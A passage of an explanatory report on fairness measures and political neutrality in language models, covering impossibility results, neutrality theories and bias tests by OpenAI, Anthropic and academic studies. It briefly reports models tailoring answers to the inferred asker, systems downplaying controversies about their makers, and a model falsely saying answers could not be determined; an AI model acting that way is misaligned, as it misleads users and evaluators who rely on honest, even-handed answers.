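- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of false claims that the chatbot fails to flag.
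- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of true claims that it wrongly flags.

Chouldechova's formula connects them:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose that, for both newspapers, 80 percent of the claims the chatbot flags are false (a PPV of 0.8) and it misses 20 percent of the false claims (an FNR of 0.2). Suppose also that 500 of every 1,000 claims in the *Herald* are false, compared with 200 of every 1,000 in the *Courier*. In the *Herald*, the chatbot flags 400 of the 500 false claims. Since these make up 80 percent of its flags, it must also flag 100 of the 500 true claims, a false positive rate of 0.20. In the *Courier*, it flags 160 of the 200 false claims and 40 of the 800 true ones, a false positive rate of 0.05.

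The *Herald*'s editor can object that the chatbot is four times as likely to flag a true claim if the *Herald* prints it. The developer can answer that the flags are equally reliable for both newspapers. Both are right. The developer could demand stronger evidence before flagging a claim in the *Herald*, but the chatbot would then miss more of the *Herald*'s false claims. In the COMPAS data, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended, so no adjustment could have made the ratings equally reliable for both groups and also equalised both error rates between them.

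Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores expressed as probabilities. They consider three conditions. Scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30 percent of the people given a 30 percent chance of having a property actually have it. People who have the property should receive the same average score in both groups, and so should people who lack it. All three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judges.

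The choice between measures depends on how a mistake affects people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests equal false negative rates for a screening test that only leads to a second look, since the main danger is missing someone. For a decision to detain people, it emphasises equal false positive rates, because each false positive means locking up someone who would not have offended. A doctor who applies one threshold to every patient's risk score needs the score to be calibrated.

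*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. The newspaper example gives some support to this view, but it also shows that the rates alone don't explain why they differ. Perhaps more of the *Herald*'s true claims are poorly sourced, and the chatbot would flag such claims wherever they appeared. Or perhaps it counts the *Herald*'s name as evidence against a claim, and so penalizes a careful reporter there for colleagues' mistakes. The second possibility is much easier to call unfair, yet both could produce the same four numbers. A tester could tell them apart by giving the chatbot identical claims under each newspaper's name.

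These results apply to generative models only when someone uses them to sort cases and can later check whether the cases were sorted correctly, as in résumé screening or flagging false claims. They don't apply to essays, pictures or advice, where nobody can say which outputs are false positives. Anthis and colleagues argue that a general-purpose model can't satisfy even one demanding fairness measure everywhere, because it serves too many groups and purposes. They recommend testing models in particular uses, which seems right. A developer can show that a model treats two groups of job applicants equally by a stated measure, but not that it is fair in general.

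### Comparing a model with a population

One possible baseline for a model's answer on whether the minimum wage should rise is what people think. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), an influential early comparison, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to language models and compared the spread of answers with the spread within US demographic groups. They found large mismatches, but the models they tested are long out of date.

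Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, compared 106 newer and older models with about 95,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, an international poll on subjects such as religion, politics and family. They gave each model 242 of the survey's questions, each set in 625 situations. They scored the models' and people's answers on ten values, including tradition, security and stimulation, and measured how far each model was from the worldwide human average. Models available only through their developers' services were on average 87 percent further from that average than people typically were from each other. The figure was 15 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 22 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 186 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

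Most of these models were further from the most similar country than any two countries were from each other, so comparing them with a particular country would not have made them look unbiased. A critic might prefer that comparison because nobody holds the world's average opinion. In a representative set of 21 models, 11 also gave less varied answers than the population of any country. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they used surveys designed for people and mostly English prompts, so the distances may partly reflect how models handle questionnaires.

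A model can also rank priorities in the same order as people but weight them differently. Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Alignment in LLMs*, compared 75 models with 376 people on six priorities for AI systems, such as performance, social good and ethics. Most models ranked the priorities in the same order as people did, but some exaggerated the gaps between them. Lau and colleagues caution that this measures models' stated priorities, which may differ from how the models behave.

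Even a developer who could make a chatbot match a population's views exactly would have to decide what matching means. Suppose 60 percent of a country's adults want a higher minimum wage. The chatbot could tell 60 percent of its users that the wage should rise and the rest that it should not, which would reproduce public opinion overall but leave each user's answer to chance. It could side with the majority every time, which would leave out the minority's view. Or it could describe public opinion instead of imitating it, by telling every user that 60 percent are in favour and explaining why people disagree. Only this approach gives each user an accurate picture of public opinion.

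For factual questions, imitating a population is usually a mistake. Suppose a quarter of adults believe the federal minimum wage is $10 an hour and everyone else knows it is $7.25. A chatbot that gave each answer as often as adults do would misinform a quarter of its users, and its answers would have a statistical bias of about 69 cents, the average amount by which they were too high. When the evidence is hard to interpret, as it is on how minimum wages affect jobs, economists' opinions are a better guide than the public's. But if most economists were wrong about job losses, a chatbot that matched them perfectly would be wrong too.

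Matching people's factual errors makes sense when someone wants to study those errors. A researcher who uses a model in place of survey respondents needs it to make the same mistakes as real respondents, at the same rate. Zhang and colleagues advise against using current models this way because the models' answers are too uniform to stand in for a human population.

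## Can a model be politically neutral?

A chatbot is politically neutral if it doesn't favour some political viewpoints over others. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no model can be fully neutral, although developers can approximate neutrality and often should. They give several arguments, some from philosophy and some about how language models work. Some rule out a particular kind of neutrality, but others show only that neutrality is difficult or that nobody can be sure of having achieved it.

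### The arguments that neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues argue that nobody can discuss a political topic without taking some position, because even neutrality favours values such as tolerance and civility. A chatbot that calmly explains both sides of the minimum-wage debate implies that the question deserves calm discussion, and someone who thinks low pay is an outrage may disagree. But the chatbot can do this without favouring a higher or lower minimum wage. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), the political theorist Alan Patten points out that people often have non-neutral reasons for being neutral. The US would still be neutral in a dispute between Denmark and Norway if it stayed out to keep Sweden's friendship. Fisher and colleagues' argument therefore rules out only neutrality about all values at once, which few people ask for.

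Fisher and colleagues also argue that there is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are a political position too. Iwasa (2010) supports this with arithmetic in *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*. Suppose one person wants the state to supply −4 units of something and another wants 6. The state can supply 1, which is equally far from both. If a third person wants exactly 1, supplying 1 favours that person, and no amount is equally far from all three. This is a good objection to a chatbot that recommends a $16 minimum wage as a compromise, since some people want exactly $16. It is a weaker objection to a chatbot that describes the competing proposals and recommends none, although somebody must still decide how much space each proposal gets.

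There is also evidence that models have no stable centre. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write about 14 topics in 16 languages. Each model argued for one side of a topic, argued for the other, and wrote neutrally, and the researchers measured where its neutral passages fell between its two arguments. Most of the variation, 88 percent, was among prompts on the same topic, in the same language, to the same model. Of the remaining, systematic variation, the language of the prompt explained 62 percent and the choice of model only 12 percent. The researchers used a single translation of each prompt, so some of the difference between languages may come from the translations.

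Another argument is that silence favours the stronger side. Iwasa quotes an example that the philosopher Joseph Raz used, in which two children quarrel and each asks their father for support. The older child will win whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Raz concluded that the father can be neutral and still be unfair to the younger child. The example therefore shows that neutrality is sometimes the wrong choice, not that it is impossible.

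Raz's stronger argument is that neutrality depends on the baseline, and that there are no rational grounds for preferring one baseline to another. Suppose Uruguay, which had no ties with either side when Somalia and Ethiopia were at war, could have sold both countries something that only one of them lacked. Withholding the goods hurts that country if the baseline is trade, while selling them helps it if the baseline is no trade. Wojciech Sadurski replied that the right baseline depends on what the warring countries could reasonably expect from Uruguay, but Iwasa objects that reasonable expectations can differ too. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses to discuss the minimum wage does nothing to change the $7.25 rate, so it is neutral compared with a world without chatbots, but perhaps not compared with a chatbot that explains the case for an increase.

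Fisher and colleagues add that nobody can fully check whether a decision was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the decision-maker's intent is hidden. But a model could be neutral even if nobody can prove it. A tester can also partly check a chatbot's neutrality by comparing its answers to opposing requests, without knowing what its developer intended.

Fisher and colleagues' technical arguments are that training data and human ratings are slanted, and that a model that is neutral on average can still give a particular answer that is slanted. These are serious practical problems, but Fisher and colleagues themselves call the complete removal of bias an unsolved research challenge. Random sampling may not be the main source of inconsistency. When Amayuelas and colleagues had models always choose the most probable next token, answers varied just as much among prompts, so the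 wording caused that variation.

Fisher and colleagues justify their search for approximations of neutrality by quoting Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". But Iwasa reads the book it comes from as arguing that a state cannot even approximate neutrality. The two readings are compatible if degrees of neutrality exist only relative to a baseline. People who agree on a baseline can say that one answer is more neutral than another, but Raz's argument suggests that they may have no neutral way to choose the baseline.

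### Neutral in aim, justification or effect

Political philosophers usually ask whether a state is neutral between its citizens' ideas of a good life. John Rawls described one version of neutrality, in which the state does nothing *intended* to favour one such idea over another. Patten calls this neutrality of aim. A developer would violate it by training a chatbot to win support for a higher minimum wage.

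Neutrality of justification requires that the fundamental reason for a policy not depend on judging one way of life better than another. A developer would violate it by having the chatbot start with job losses because the company's managers believe in free markets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that some philosophers prefer this version because officials' aims are hard to see, while anyone can examine the reasons they give in public.

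Neutrality of effect requires that a policy leave no side better off than its rivals, relative to some baseline, unless the state compensates the others. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), Rawls thought this was impossible and that trying to counteract such effects was futile, because institutions such as schools inevitably influence which ideas flourish. It would also be undesirable in a chatbot, because an AI system that never changed anyone's political views would have to hide the facts most likely to change them, as Stray, Yang and colleagues point out in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026). One participant in their study read an answer about the minimum wage from Google's Gemini and commented, "It can hurt people as well", which had not occurred to them before. A chatbot neutral in effect would have had to leave that point out or offset it with something equally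 persuasive.

Neutral aims and justifications are easier to achieve, but they don't rule out obvious favouritism. Patten imagines a state that establishes the majority's religion only because this will make the government seem more legitimate. Similarly, a developer might have its chatbot side with the majority on the minimum wage purely to keep more customers. The developer's reason is commercial and doesn't depend on which policy is better, but the chatbot's answers still favour one side.

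Patten therefore proposes neutrality of treatment, which means giving each side equivalent help. A town that opens its sports field to every team treats softball and cricket players alike, even if too few people want to play cricket to hold a game. Similarly, a chatbot that writes equally good speeches for a trade union and a restaurant owners' association treats them alike, even if one speech wins over more people. This resembles what AI developers call even-handedness. It is also the easiest kind of neutrality to test, because a tester only needs to compare the speeches.

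It is less clear whether a company has to be neutral in any of these ways. Fisher and colleagues say the abstract principles apply to private developers as well as states. But Patten bases his case for state neutrality partly on Rawls's point that taxing people for benefits only others want is unfair, and he says this reason doesn't apply in the same way to individuals. Nobody is forced to pay for a particular chatbot, and few people object when a union publishes a partisan newsletter. *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a hypothetical government that worries about liberal bias and orders AI companies to reflect diverse viewpoints. Such a government would have to decide which viewpoints count as diverse, and that decision could compromise its own neutrality.

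Companies have other reasons to be neutral. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) notes that many tell the public that their models are neutral or that they are trying to make them so, and customers can fairly expect a company to keep its word. The case for neutrality is stronger for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users and few rivals than for a small one built for campaigners. Companies are also parties to some disputes, and *Corporate Loyalty* reports that some AI systems downplay controversies about the companies that made them.

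### Eight ways to approximate neutrality

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of political neutrality and rate each on usefulness, safety, clarity, fairness and user agency, meaning the user's control over what information they get. None of the eight has all five qualities.

| Approximation | Formal definition | In words | Qualities it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | M(x) = ∅ | The output is empty | Usefulness, user agency |
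| Avoidance | dist(M(x), {y*}) > k | The output differs in meaning from the direct answer, y*, by more than a chosen amount, k | Clarity, user agency |
| Reasonable pluralism | M(x) = {y₁, …, yₘ} | The output contains all m reasonable viewpoints | Safety, clarity |
| Output transparency | M(x) = {yᵢ, b(i)} | An answer with slant i includes a description of that slant, b(i) | Safety, fairness |
| Uniform neutrality | M(x, given K) ≈ M(x, given L) | The output stays about the same when background facts about the user or topic change from K to L | User agency |
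| Reflective neutrality | For every user Uⱼ, use Mⱼ | Each user gets a model that shares their slant, j | Safety, fairness |
| System transparency | Mᵢ, B(i) | The developer describes the model's overall slant, B(i) | Safety, fairness |
| Neutrality through diversity | Var({M₁(x), …, Mₙ(x)}) > k | The answers of n different models vary by more than a chosen amount | Safety, clarity |

The first four rows concern single answers, such as a reply about whether to raise the minimum wage. A refusal is fair to both sides because it helps neither. Iwasa dismisses a similar option, supplying 1,000 units to people who want −4, 1 and 6. That amount is almost equally far from what each of them wants, but it is no use to anyone. A chatbot that refused only one side's requests would also be biased overall.

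A chatbot using avoidance might answer a question about raising the minimum wage by saying that the federal minimum has been $7.25 since 2009. Fisher and colleagues warn that stating a current figure can seem to endorse it, though here the date might instead suggest that an increase is overdue. Their formal definition of avoidance is also too weak, because it requires only that a reply be distant from the direct answer. A story about a restaurant that closed after a wage increase could satisfy the definition and still be slanted.

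Under reasonable pluralism, the chatbot would explain the likely gains in pay, the risk to the least skilled workers, and perhaps the case for minimums that vary by region. This gives the user the most information, but the answer is long and somebody has to decide which views are reasonable. Under output transparency, the chatbot could recommend an increase and disclose that the recommendation gives most weight to the total earnings of low-paid workers. The user would know which value judgment to question, but would still hear only one side.

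Two of the approximations for whole systems, uniform neutrality and reflective neutrality, conflict because a developer can't choose both for the same question. In Timoneda's conversations about abortion, Gemma showed uniform neutrality by refusing, and GPT showed reflective neutrality by matching its position to the user's. Fisher and colleagues took reflective neutrality from therapists who repeat a patient's thoughts back to them. But it is hard to call a chatbot neutral when it tells both supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage that they are right.

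Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" for system transparency, which would show a model's leanings on several dimensions, with separate versions for different countries and languages. Diversity across models relies on users to consult several chatbots or choose one whose slant they know, as newspaper readers can. This works only if the models differ and developers disclose how, but Fisher and colleagues note that most models at the time leaned liberal.

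### Three kinds of pluralism

Reasonable pluralism is close to Overton pluralism, one of three ideas in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. An Overton-pluralistic model presents every reasonable answer to a question. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to do this, whereas an earlier system combined the outputs of several models.

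Steerable pluralism means a model can faithfully answer from a chosen perspective, such as a union economist's. It differs from reflective neutrality because users can ask for a perspective they don't share. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as some population does. Survey researchers need this, but Sorensen and colleagues ask which population a general-purpose chatbot should match. Of the three, only Overton pluralism offers each user several sides in a single answer.

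Stray and colleagues propose a method for choosing among pluralistic answers. People on each side of an issue rate their approval of the possible answers. The researchers discard an answer if another one pleases one side more without pleasing the other side less. From the rest, they choose the answer for which the two sides' approval scores are closest. This method doesn't need a centre point on a left-right scale.

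They tested it on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including a $15 federal minimum wage. A balanced answer gave each side a short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. On a scale from 0 to 1, approval of this answer averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of each issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side. Answers that took a person's own side scored slightly higher, at about 0.75. The balanced answer was the best by Stray and colleagues' definition on 60 percent of the issues. It did worse on abortion, where conservatives' approval was 26 percent lower for the balanced answer than for one that took their side.

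Some critics argue that treating unequal groups equally preserves the power of the stronger one. Stray and colleagues reply that their method gives a minority's approval as much weight as the majority's, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. They accept that unequal weights may sometimes be better.

### How existing models answered

Fisher and colleagues also tested how ten models handled different kinds of question. They first decided which response they wanted for each kind. They wanted direct answers to 44 questions about voting and 48 about universal rights, refusals of 30 harmful requests, and several viewpoints on 150 questions of political opinion. They also asked about 17 conspiracy theories. OpenAI's GPT-4o then classified the replies. The results for four models included:

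| Response | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several viewpoints on political opinion | 99% | 98% | 92% | 69% |
| One side of a political opinion, unlabelled | 1% | 0% | 8% | 21% |
| Direct answer about universal rights | 65% | 8% | 65% | 21% |
| Refusal of a harmful request | 100% | 93% | 70% | 17% |

R1's low refusal rate looks worse than it was, because R1 avoided the harmful question without openly refusing in another 67 percent of cases. Claude appears the most cautious about rights, mostly presenting several viewpoints, but this result is the least reliable because human raters agreed with GPT-4o's classifications only 50 percent of the time on universal rights, compared with 75 percent overall.

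Developers have since replaced all four models. The test also checked only whether a reply included several viewpoints, so a reply could pass with three strong arguments for one side and one weak argument for the other.

### False balance

An answer can also mislead by treating the sides too equally. Suppose nine good studies of a policy find little effect on jobs and one equally good study finds a large effect. If a chatbot gives each finding one paragraph, many readers will think the evidence is evenly divided. Critics call this false balance, or "bothsidesism". Fisher and colleagues add that if one side's sources are less reliable, a chatbot may have to include misinformation to give both sides equal space.

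Sorensen and colleagues suggest telling the user how much support each answer has. If asked how the minimum wage affects jobs, a chatbot could say that the median published estimate implies fairly small job losses, and explain why Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez think such results are fragile. If asked whether to raise the minimum wage, giving each side roughly equal space makes more sense, because studies can't settle a disagreement about values.

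Stray and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate facts from values so neatly, because people's values also affect which sources they trust. They expect people on each side to object to the other side's misleading arguments, which would push models that seek equal approval towards accuracy. But they haven't tested this, and people can approve of an error because it comforts them.

A complaint about false balance can be partisan too. One study participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying "There are not two sides of this coin". But whether parents should be able to spend public money on private schools is largely a question of values, so a chatbot that left out one side would be favoring the other.

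### Who decides what is contested?

A developer that wants its chatbot to present several views on contested questions needs a rule for deciding which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer *correct* if someone can conclusively verify it or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. They call it *reasonable* if the evidence is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. Under the second definition, a widespread mistake about the current federal minimum wage would count as reasonable, even though anyone can look up the real figure. When an answer can be checked, the rule should rely on the evidence rather than on how many people agree.

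Fisher and colleagues offer an example decision tree that first separates requests for information from requests for opinions. For an opinion, the next questions are whether the user has specified a viewpoint, whether people debate several perspectives, and whether a balanced overview is feasible. "Should the minimum wage be raised?" leads to reasonable pluralism. For information, the questions are whether people dispute the facts and whether the user is asking in good faith. The question about job losses also leads to reasonable pluralism. But a sincere question about a conspiracy theory would as well, because the result depends on whether people dispute a claim, not on how good their evidence is.

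Their example of an opinion question with little or no debate is "Should we have slavery?", but in 1850 it was among the most fiercely debated questions in the US. Patten's account handles this case better. He bases neutrality on people's fair opportunity to direct their own lives, so a state has no reason to be neutral towards views that would deny others that opportunity. By that standard, a chatbot in 1850 would not have had to be neutral about slavery, however many people supported it.

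Stray and colleagues suggest another method, which is to group a population by opinion and represent every like-minded group above a certain size. With four positions to fill and 1,000 people, any like-minded group of at least 250 would be entitled to representation. This limits the developer's discretion, but a view held only by a few well-informed economists could be left out.

Somebody also has to choose the rule. Developers know their systems best but have commercial interests, and a public vote may neglect minorities. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that choosing who sets the criteria for their nutrition label is itself a political decision. A government could make the label compulsory, but the ruling party might then demand a score for how well each model supports the country's leader. Civil society groups would be more independent, but they have little money and usually rely on companies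 to cooperate.

Deciding how much evidence settles a factual question also involves value judgments, as the argument about inductive risk showed, but a developer can publish its standard and apply it to claims from every side. If its chatbot treats the effects of the minimum wage as contested and those of rent control as settled, critics can use the published standard to check whether differences in the evidence and the level of disagreement justify this.

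## How is political bias measured, and what do the measurements show?

A developer's published standard helps critics only if they can test whether the developer's model follows it. Researchers give models political questionnaires, compare how they respond to opposing requests, or have people or other models judge how slanted the replies are. The results often conflict, partly because the tests measure different things.

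### Questionnaires

The simplest method is to give a model a questionnaire written for people. Researchers most often use the Political Compass Test, which presents 62 statements, each with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". A formula turns the answers into two scores, one from economic left to economic right and the other from libertarian to authoritarian. In 2023 Hartmann and colleagues found that ChatGPT scored as left-libertarian on the test, and later studies found the same lean in many other models.

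Critics soon doubted that such scores meant much. People rarely tell a chatbot to pick one of four options, and a chatbot that would normally explain both sides of the minimum-wage debate can't do so on this test. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) compared forced choices with answers in the models' own words and found that the answers changed with wording and framing.

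In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) measured how unstable the scores are. They tested eight models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, using 300 versions of the test at a time. The versions differed in language, instructions, option order and whether the options had letters or numbers. Changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The larger models still leaned left and libertarian on average. The largest Gemma model's answers leaned that way on about 70 percent of the statements, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

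A score near the centre is harder to interpret. The smallest Gemma model scored there, but its answers leaned left and libertarian exactly half the time, as random guesses would. Debevc and colleagues reversed the order of the options in some versions, so a model that always chose the first option would also score near the centre. Without this reversal, such a model would answer "strongly disagree" to everything and score 4.36 points towards authoritarian. The centre is also a poor baseline because it doesn't represent any population's average opinion.

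Debevc and colleagues also worked out the website's unpublished formula by submitting 372 sets of random answers. Eighteen of the statements affect the economic score and 43 affect the social score. The remaining one, about whether free markets need restrictions on monopolies, affects neither.

Telling the largest Gemma model to answer as a centrist mostly changed how strongly it expressed itself. It chose one of the two "strongly" options for 21 percent of the economic statements, down from 61 percent without the instruction. But it still leaned left on 64 percent of them, compared with 71 percent before.

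The score also depends on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models three questionnaires, including one made up of Pew Research Center poll questions that Democrats and Republicans had already answered. The models' answers were closer to the Democrats' on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions that divided the parties most. When the researchers put the sentence "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question" before each question, the range fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the stated asker was a progressive Democrat, it rose to between 85 and 93 percent.

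Törnberg and Schimmel suspect that models given an unlabelled questionnaire assume that an academic is asking and expects left-leaning answers. When they asked the models to describe the likely asker, 94 percent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic. When they asked which option that person wanted to hear, 75 percent of the time the models chose the one Democrats favour. These results are suggestive, but a model's account of its own behaviour can be wrong. The added sentence is also ambiguous, because a model could read it as a request to answer as a conservative Republican would. Even so, changes this large mean that a single questionnaire score is little help in predicting the answers a conservative user will get.

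Other researchers use voting records from real legislatures instead of invented statements. In *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026) compared models' voting predictions with recorded parliamentary votes, which let them place models and parties on the same political map. The scores are easier to interpret because readers can see which party a model resembles. But a vote is still a forced choice, and few users ask a chatbot to vote.

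### OpenAI's five axes

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that uses open questions instead. It has about 500 prompts, with five wordings for each of 100 topics. On border policy, the neutral prompt is about the border's role in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. Two others are mildly slanted but calm, and the remaining two are "charged" and angry. The charged liberal prompt includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative prompt begins "Our country is being invaded".

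A second model, GPT-5 thinking, then marks each reply for five kinds of bias:

- *User invalidation* means dismissing the user's viewpoint in political terms, for example by putting a user's phrase "living wage" in scare quotes.
- *User escalation* means amplifying the user's slant. If the user complains about greedy employers, the reply might call them heartless as well.
- *Personal political expression* means presenting a political opinion as the model's own, as in "I think the minimum wage should rise".
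- *Asymmetric coverage* means emphasising one side where there are several legitimate ones and the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer.
- *Political refusal* means declining to discuss a political question without a good reason.

The scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI gives worst-case scores of 0.138 for its older model o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o, and says the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Bias was rare when the prompts were neutral or mildly slanted, and moderate when they were charged. Charged liberal prompts affected the replies more than charged conservative ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

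OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of replies showed any sign of political bias. The figure is low partly because it is a share of all replies, most of which have nothing to do with politics. If 1 percent of replies were political, 0.01 percent of all replies would be 1 percent of the political ones. The estimate also depends on what counts as a sign of bias. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity scored above zero.

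The most serious objection is that none of the five axes measures accuracy. Edwards (2025) notes in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that OpenAI never defines "bias" and that its axes focus on stopping certain behaviours. A chatbot could wrongly tell a user that the federal minimum wage is $10, present both sides of the debate politely, and get a perfect score. Conversely, Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* mentions studies in which models that focused on factual accuracy appeared biased because the facts favoured one side.

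A model can show little bias on a test and still get many answers wrong, so bias and accuracy need separate scores. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering tests models for social stereotypes using short stories about two people, each followed by a question such as which of them was forgetful. Only some of the stories contain the answer. Anthropic reported results for Claude Sonnet 5 in its 2026 system card, the document that a developer publishes about a model's tests. When the story contained the answer, the model's bias score was 1.93 percent, close to the ideal of zero. But it answered only 72.4 percent of those questions correctly, compared with 88.1 percent for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. Almost all of the difference came from Sonnet 5 saying that nobody could determine the answer, even though the story stated it.

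### Anthropic's paired prompts

A model can also show covert bias, favouring one side through framing, caveats or effort without stating an opinion. For example, it might write a rousing speech for a union that wants a higher minimum wage, and a dull one full of caveats for a restaurant owners' association that opposes it. A tester who read only the second speech might think the model was just cautious, so the test has to compare the two.

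Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that does this with 1,350 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair concern the same topic but come from opposing political perspectives. They cover 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on three measures:

- *Even-handedness* is high if both replies are helpful and have similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
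- *Opposing perspectives* records whether replies acknowledge the other side's arguments or include caveats.
- *Refusals* records how often the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 at 96, Claude Opus 4.1 at 95, Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 94, GPT-5 at 89 and Meta's Llama 4 at 66. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views most often, in 46 percent of replies, compared with 35 percent for Sonnet 4.5, 34 percent for Grok 4 and 31 percent for Llama 4. Acknowledging opposing views isn't always good for the user, since someone who wants a persuasive speech may not want counterarguments in it. Refusal rates ranged from almost zero for Grok 4 to 9 percent for Llama 4.

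Anthropic tested the models under different conditions. Its own models had a system prompt telling them to be even-handed, Grok and Llama had their developers' system prompts, and GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can make an appreciable difference, so GPT-5's lower score may be partly due to not having one. The test also covered mainly American politics and only the first reply in a conversation, so it would not detect a chatbot becoming more partisan as a user kept pressing it.

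Anthropic has continued to use the test. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, includes a section on political even-handedness. In the earlier card for Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model was within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 on even-handedness. Sonnet 5 presented opposing perspectives almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6 and refused 4.7 percent of requests, the fewest of the three. Anthropic had updated the test by then, which changed older models' scores, so figures from different cards aren't directly comparable.

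### Equal help and a lean of its own

Törnberg and Schimmel gave the Political Compass Test to three of the models that Anthropic tested. They used their own scale, from −2 on the left to 2 on the right.

| Model | Political Compass score | Even-handedness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | between −1.18 and −1.10 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | between −1.18 and −1.10 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.42 | 66% |

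Llama 4 was the closest to the centre on the questionnaire but the least even-handed when it helped opposing sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned clearly left when it had to choose, yet it gave both sides nearly equal help. The two studies used different settings, and three models are too few to establish a pattern. But the studies' results can both be true, just as a professional speechwriter may write equally well for either party and still vote for one of them.

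Which result matters more depends on what the user wants. The union and the restaurant owners' association both need an even-handed model and have little reason to care how it would answer a questionnaire. The model's lean matters more to someone who asks it whether the minimum wage should rise and insists on a yes or no.

### Which requests are true opposites?

A paired test depends on well-matched pairs, and political opposites can be hard to define. The opposite of "Argue that the minimum wage should rise to $25" could be an argument for keeping it at $7.25, for a smaller increase or for having no minimum at all. A model might write a strong case for keeping it at $7.25 and a weak one for having no minimum, so its score would depend on which opposite the tester chose.

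Opposing prompts can also differ in tone. OpenAI's charged liberal prompt about the border mentions dying children, while the conservative one asks why the military isn't making the border safer. If the liberal prompts are angrier, that could explain why they affected the replies more.

Anthropic's grader checks for evidence of similar strength on both sides, which could reward false balance when one side has stronger evidence. The test includes requests to evaluate evidence, and a model that accurately reported an imbalance in response could lose marks.

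A study of 16 languages by Amayuelas and colleagues shows how much the choice of pairs can affect the interpretation of results. They graded 12,318 pairs of model-written passages, one for a position and one against it, and found that the models helped one side more in 14.5 percent of pairs. On most topics, more than 82 percent of pairs were even-handed, but on gender, immigration and climate change the share was between 60 and 75 percent. All 11 models did worse on those three topics. When a model helped one side more, that side was 11.5 times as likely to be the one in favour as the one against. The models also hedged more when arguing against a position.

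Refusals were rare, with 790 among about 74,000 passages, but they followed the same pattern. Models refused to argue against a position 2.86 times as often as they refused to argue for one, and three of the 11 models accounted for most of this. Refusals don't explain the unequal help, however, because the four models that almost never refused were also less even-handed on the three worst topics.

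This does not show a bias towards the left, because arguing "for" meant supporting environmental policies when the topic was climate change but supporting security measures when it was crime. Some pairs also don't represent ordinary party positions. One template produces requests for editorials supporting or opposing gender equality policies, and models also had to argue for and against democracy. Patten's argument that a state need not be neutral towards views that deny others a fair opportunity would justify some of the difference. Anthropic's example of Democratic and Republican healthcare policies is a better match, though pairs built around two parties leave out opinions that neither party holds.

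Testing only in English would also have missed differences between languages. Amayuelas and colleagues found almost no general tendency for a language to push models towards one political side. Two languages could produce different results on one topic and similar or reversed results on another. The gap was widest on democracy. A developer therefore can't correct a model's answers in Thai, for example, by shifting them all in the same direction, and has to test each topic in each language. On the Political Compass Test, Debevc and colleagues found no simple divide between widely used languages and others. Slovenian could move a score as much as French.

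### Asking people to judge the slant

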